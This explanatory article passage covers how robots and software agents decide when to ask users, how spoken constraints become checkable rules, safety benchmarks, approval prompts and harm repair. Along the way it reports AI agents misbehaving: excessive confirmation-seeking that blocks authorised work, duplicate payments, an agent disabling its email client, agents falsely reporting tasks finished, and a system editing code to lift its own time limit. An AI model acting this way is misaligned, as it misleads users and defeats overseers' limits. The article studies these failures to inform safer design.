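That share is an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have collected, but a designer usually collects only one. With 99 cases and ε at 15%, there is a 1% chance that the set gives a true success rate below about 76%. With 400 cases, that threshold rises to about 81%. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and lower ε until they can guarantee the target rate with 99% confidence. For a target of 85%, this requires an ε of about 11%.

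For a task with several steps, the method scores each calibration run by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step. It sets one threshold from these scores and uses it at every step. The 85% success rate then applies to the whole task. If it applied to each step separately and errors were independent, a robot would complete a five-step task only 44% of the time.

The guarantee doesn't cover side effects that no option mentions. Option D, for example, doesn't mention the fresh varnish beside the boxes. If the user picks D, the robot crosses the varnish and the method still counts the task as a success. Option E doesn't help, because it covers actions missing from the list, not missing consequences of the listed actions. A designer could have the model add predicted effects to each option, as in "walk around the boxes, over the shiny floor, and leave door 2 open",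 but the user would still see only the effects the model predicted.

The guarantee also treats all errors alike. If one errand in ten involves something fragile, the robot could get all of those wrong and still reach 85% overall by getting about 94% of the others right. A designer who cares about fragile things would need a separate set of calibration cases for them.

### How often the robot asks

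Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with real robots on two kinds of task. In an office kitchen, a robot picked up objects and put some of them in a drawer or a bin. At a table, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, about which it had only partial information.

| | Kitchen | Sorting food |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 85% | 75% |
| Correct plan | 87% | 76% |
| Task completed | 76% | 74% |
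| Trials in which the robot asked | 67% | 92% |
| Correct plan if it never asked | 62% | 41% |

The robot met its planning target in both the kitchen and sorting trials, but it completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, because a robot with a correct plan can still drop things. It also asked often. A simpler rule keeps adding the most likely options until their probabilities reach a set total. With that rule, the robot had to ask even more often to achieve the same planning success, in 81% of kitchen trials and every sorting trial.

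A poor language model makes the robot ask more questions rather than make more errors. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E whatever the options were. KnowNo still reached its planning target with it, but asked for help 86% of the time. The models in these experiments are more than three years old, and a current one should need fewer questions, although it would have to be calibrated again. Labelling the cases took 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones.

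*CoFineLLM* (2025) tries to reduce the number of questions directly by training the language model further so that fewer options pass the threshold. It reports smaller sets of options and fewer requests for help than its baselines. *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to agents that navigate using written directions and what they see. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists other successors, including one that revises plans against explicit assumptions and one for web agents that combines uncertainty about single steps with uncertainty about whole runs.

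The survey also mentions a 2024 method that separates ambiguity from difficulty, which matters when deciding whether to ask. If the robot is unsure which bowl the user means, she can quickly tell it. But she may not know whether the robot will fit between the boxes, so it would do better to measure the gap.

### Turning a sentence into a rule

Once the user has answered in a sentence, the robot can pass the sentence to the language model and hope, or it can turn the sentence into something that a program can check. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, trained agents to do the second. They paid people to write thousands of constraints in their own words, of three kinds:

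- **Budgetary** constraints limit how often the agent may do something, such as walking on lava at most five times.
- **Relational** constraints set a distance, such as staying more than two steps from water.
- **Sequential** constraints depend on what has already happened, such as not walking on water after walking on grass.

One neural network reads the sentence and the agent's view of its surroundings. It produces a mask marking the squares that the constraint applies to, and a threshold for how many times the agent may enter them. For sequential constraints, it also stores where the agent has been. A second network then chooses actions using the mask and the threshold.

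Because the two parts are separate, the agent can keep what it learned about constraints when its task changes. Yang and colleagues tested this with new rewards and with sentences the agent had never seen. Their agents earned up to 11 times the reward of existing methods and broke constraints up to 1.8 times less often. But the researchers acknowledge that the problem is far from solved, and they aimed only to keep violations low on average, not to rule them out.

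A person can check a mask by looking at it, an advantage the paper doesn't discuss. If the user says "keep off the carpet", the robot can show her a floor plan with the forbidden squares shaded, and she can see at once if it has shaded the doormat instead.

Temporal logic is more exact. It is a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and some planners can enforce its formulas just as the linear program enforces a locked feature. In the office, the user's wishes might become:

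```
G ¬dirty(carpet)                       the carpet never gets dirty
G ¬( open(door1) ∧ open(door2) )       the two doors are never open together
F G shut(door2)                        door 2 ends up shut and stays shut
¬open(door2)  W  asked(Maria)          door 2 stays shut unless the robot

has asked Maria
```

*G* means "always" and *F* means "eventually". *W* means that the first statement holds until the second becomes true, if it ever does.

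This brings back the exact planner, but the translation can now be wrong. Suppose the user says, "Don't leave door 2 open." If the robot translates this as "door 2 is always shut", it can't use the door at all. If it translates it as "door 2 ends up shut", it can go through and shut the door behind it. Other mistakes are harder to spot. If the last formula used the stricter operator *U* instead of *W*, the robot would have to ask Maria even on days when it doesn't go near door 2.

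*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies conformal prediction and a check on meaning to this kind of translation. A robot could also follow KnowNo and treat the two readings of "don't leave door 2 open" as options and, if both pass the threshold, ask the user. It should ask in plain words, such as "May I open door 2 if I shut it behind me?", since few people can check a formula.

### Testing a model's judgement of physical danger

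A robot that relies on a language model to predict side effects needs one that predicts them well. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test part of this ability. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first benchmark, along with sets of rules for robots in ordinary English and a way to amend the rules automatically. In 2009, roboticists had dismissed Asimov's laws because nobody could program a rule written in English.

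*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version. It uses injury reports from American hospitals, which a language model turned into 319 written scenes and a video generator turned into 287 short clips. In another 164 tests, the model is given a picture and a physical limit, such as a maximum weight, and must point to objects that the robot may handle.

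The best models of September 2025 named the most likely injury in a written scene 92% of the time. They were much worse at judging what an action would do. The top score was 74% for judging whether an action would remove, reduce or increase the risk, and 66% for judging how serious the most likely injury would be afterwards. Models also did worse with video than with text, by 40% for GPT-5. On the picture tests, they pointed to at least one forbidden object 39% to 75% of the time.

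Predicting side effects is closer to the second task than the first, so the 74% figure is more relevant. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Jindal and colleagues also found that models broke fewer physical limits when they had more time to reason.

Even a perfect score on the benchmark would not remove the need to ask, because the benchmark leaves out questions on which people differ, such as whether a user minds a dirty carpet. Five people labelled each written scene, and the researchers discarded any scene on which the labellers disagreed. The remaining scenes describe dangers that nearly everyone recognises, such as a child with a pill in his mouth.

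Newer tests also check whether a robot asks for help. Google DeepMind (2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic in July. According to its *Evals* page, the benchmark tests whether an agent controlling a robot refuses tasks that break its limits, stops when a person comes too close, holds back tasks that the robot's action model can't handle, and asks a human when an instruction or scene is unclear. Another benchmark followed in November, on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports the company's own figure of 99.5% for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Jailbreak resistance is useful against malicious users, but it doesn't help a robot find out whether an honest user cares about a carpet.

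Refusals have become more common, at least for blatant harm. In an early benchmark described in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the most cautious of eight systems rejected only 10% of hazardous tasks. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models four unsafe instructions. Four of the models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials.

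### Whether software agents know what their tools change

Software agents have the same problem with files, emails and payments. They call tools, and a tool's description may not mention everything it changes. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool declares its effect:

| Effect | Example | Rule for the agent |
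|---|---|---|
| Pure | work out the date of next Friday | don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | find an event | don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | move an event | read the current state first |
| Destructive | delete an event, send an email | propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Sending an email counts as destructive because nobody can undo it once the recipients have read it. Each tool also declares a footprint, the list of things it reads and changes. Like the switch robot's feature list, the footprint lets a short program replay what the agent did and find every violation without a person or another model judging it.

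Before extra training, a small open model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times on the main test. Training on correct examples raised its success on those tasks from 53% to 99%, but the confirmation behavior carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request was ambiguous.

Larger models make related mistakes. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which leading agents repeated an action in 56–74% of cases where the result of the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. An agent that does this with a payment pays twice, though the user approved only one payment.

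### Whether they ask or press on

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) tested seven models on 144 simulated jobs in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 of them, the agent lacked a required detail, a way to confirm the current state, or the user's authority, and should have paused. The other 24 supplied what was missing, so the agent should have gone ahead.

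The table compares three set-ups: no policy on pausing, an instruction in the prompt to pause, and a runtime check (a program that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect). The first figure in each cell is the share of hazardous jobs the system blocked, and the second is the share of authorised jobs it completed.

| Model | No policy | Instruction in prompt | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|
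| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With an instruction in the prompt, GPT-4o completed one of 24 authorised jobs. It kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The runtime check blocked more hazardous jobs with every model and usually allowed more authorised ones. Llama, however, completed fewer authorised jobs with the check than with no policy.

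The test has only 24 authorised jobs, so each one changes the second figure by about four points. The models are also no longer the newest. Not all of the missing 10% in the last column represents harm. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report that agents sometimes refused without calling a tool, so the check had nothing to block. The results still give a designer good reason not to rely on the prompt alone.

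A weakness of the runtime check is that it relies on a second language model to read the conversation and decide whether the user has authorised an action. A designer can make that model stricter or more lenient, but can't guarantee that its judgement is correct.

### When approval becomes a habit

An approval prompt protects the user only if she understands what she is approving. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that the prompt state the exact action and what it will change, so "Delete the 14 files in the folder 'drafts'? There is no backup" is better than "Allow file access?"

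Even well-designed prompts can overwhelm a human reviewer if there are too many. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, studied people who test AI agents in a biology laboratory. They argue that a human reviewer often reviews in name only, because she has an approval button but not the time or information to use it well. In one example from earlier research, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Few users would read that much to check one answer.

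Passi and Singh also expect reliable agents to be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. That would fit the robot-arm study by Wang and colleagues if its two measures of missed errors were indeed swapped. The laboratory evidence is qualitative, though, and doesn't show how many prompts a person can handle before they stop reading them.

The share of requests that people approve wouldn't settle this either. Suppose 5 requests in 100 are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 95 and someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves all 100, so a high approval rate doesn't distinguish between them. A better test is to plant some harmful requests, with the actions disabled, and count how many the reviewer rejects.

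An agent that requests approval for every tool call, like a robot that asks about every step, could also ask less often if it planned the whole task first. It could then find the few permissions that affect its plan and request them together. One permission to delete files in a temporary folder could replace forty prompts, as long as the agent first lists any file there that looks like somebody's work.

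### Repairing harm afterwards

Some harm will happen even when the robot asks first, and people also differ on how to repair it. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons in which people weighed two plans for repairing an accident caused by a software agent, reported in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. People generally preferred quick plans aimed at the immediate problem, even if these were less thorough or did less to prevent a repeat. In scenarios about mental health support, they gave more weight to whether the plan involved consulting the user.

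When two people judged the same pair of plans, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Li and colleagues trained a model on the comparisons to choose between repair plans. People preferred its choices to an ordinary agent's, by a margin that corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. But people agreed so little that, if the repair can wait, an agent should probably ask the user how she wants the damage repaired.

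A hasty repair can cause its own side effects. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents with email accounts and full control of their own virtual machines misbehave. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its entire email client. It didn't reliably check that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so a user who asks an agent whether it has repaired the damage should also check the result herself.

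### Keeping to the answer

Asking people gives the robot a limit, but something must still enforce it. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test by the company Sakana AI of a system that ran scientific experiments. When experiments exceeded the time limit the developers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Asking more questions would not have helped, because the limit was already in place.

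*Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes work by Xu and colleagues on whether coding agents that control robots avoid an obstacle they have been told not to touch. The researchers also propose software around the agent that accounts for the obstacle when it plans routes and makes contact with objects.

In the office, a separate controller could stop the wheels at the edge of the carpet whatever the language model proposed. The controller should run where the language model can't edit it, and it needs a map of the carpet and a reliable estimate of the robot's position. It can enforce "keep off the carpet" and "never open both doors at once", but not "try not to disturb Maria" until someone works out with her what that means, such as keeping door 2 shut between two and four o'clock.
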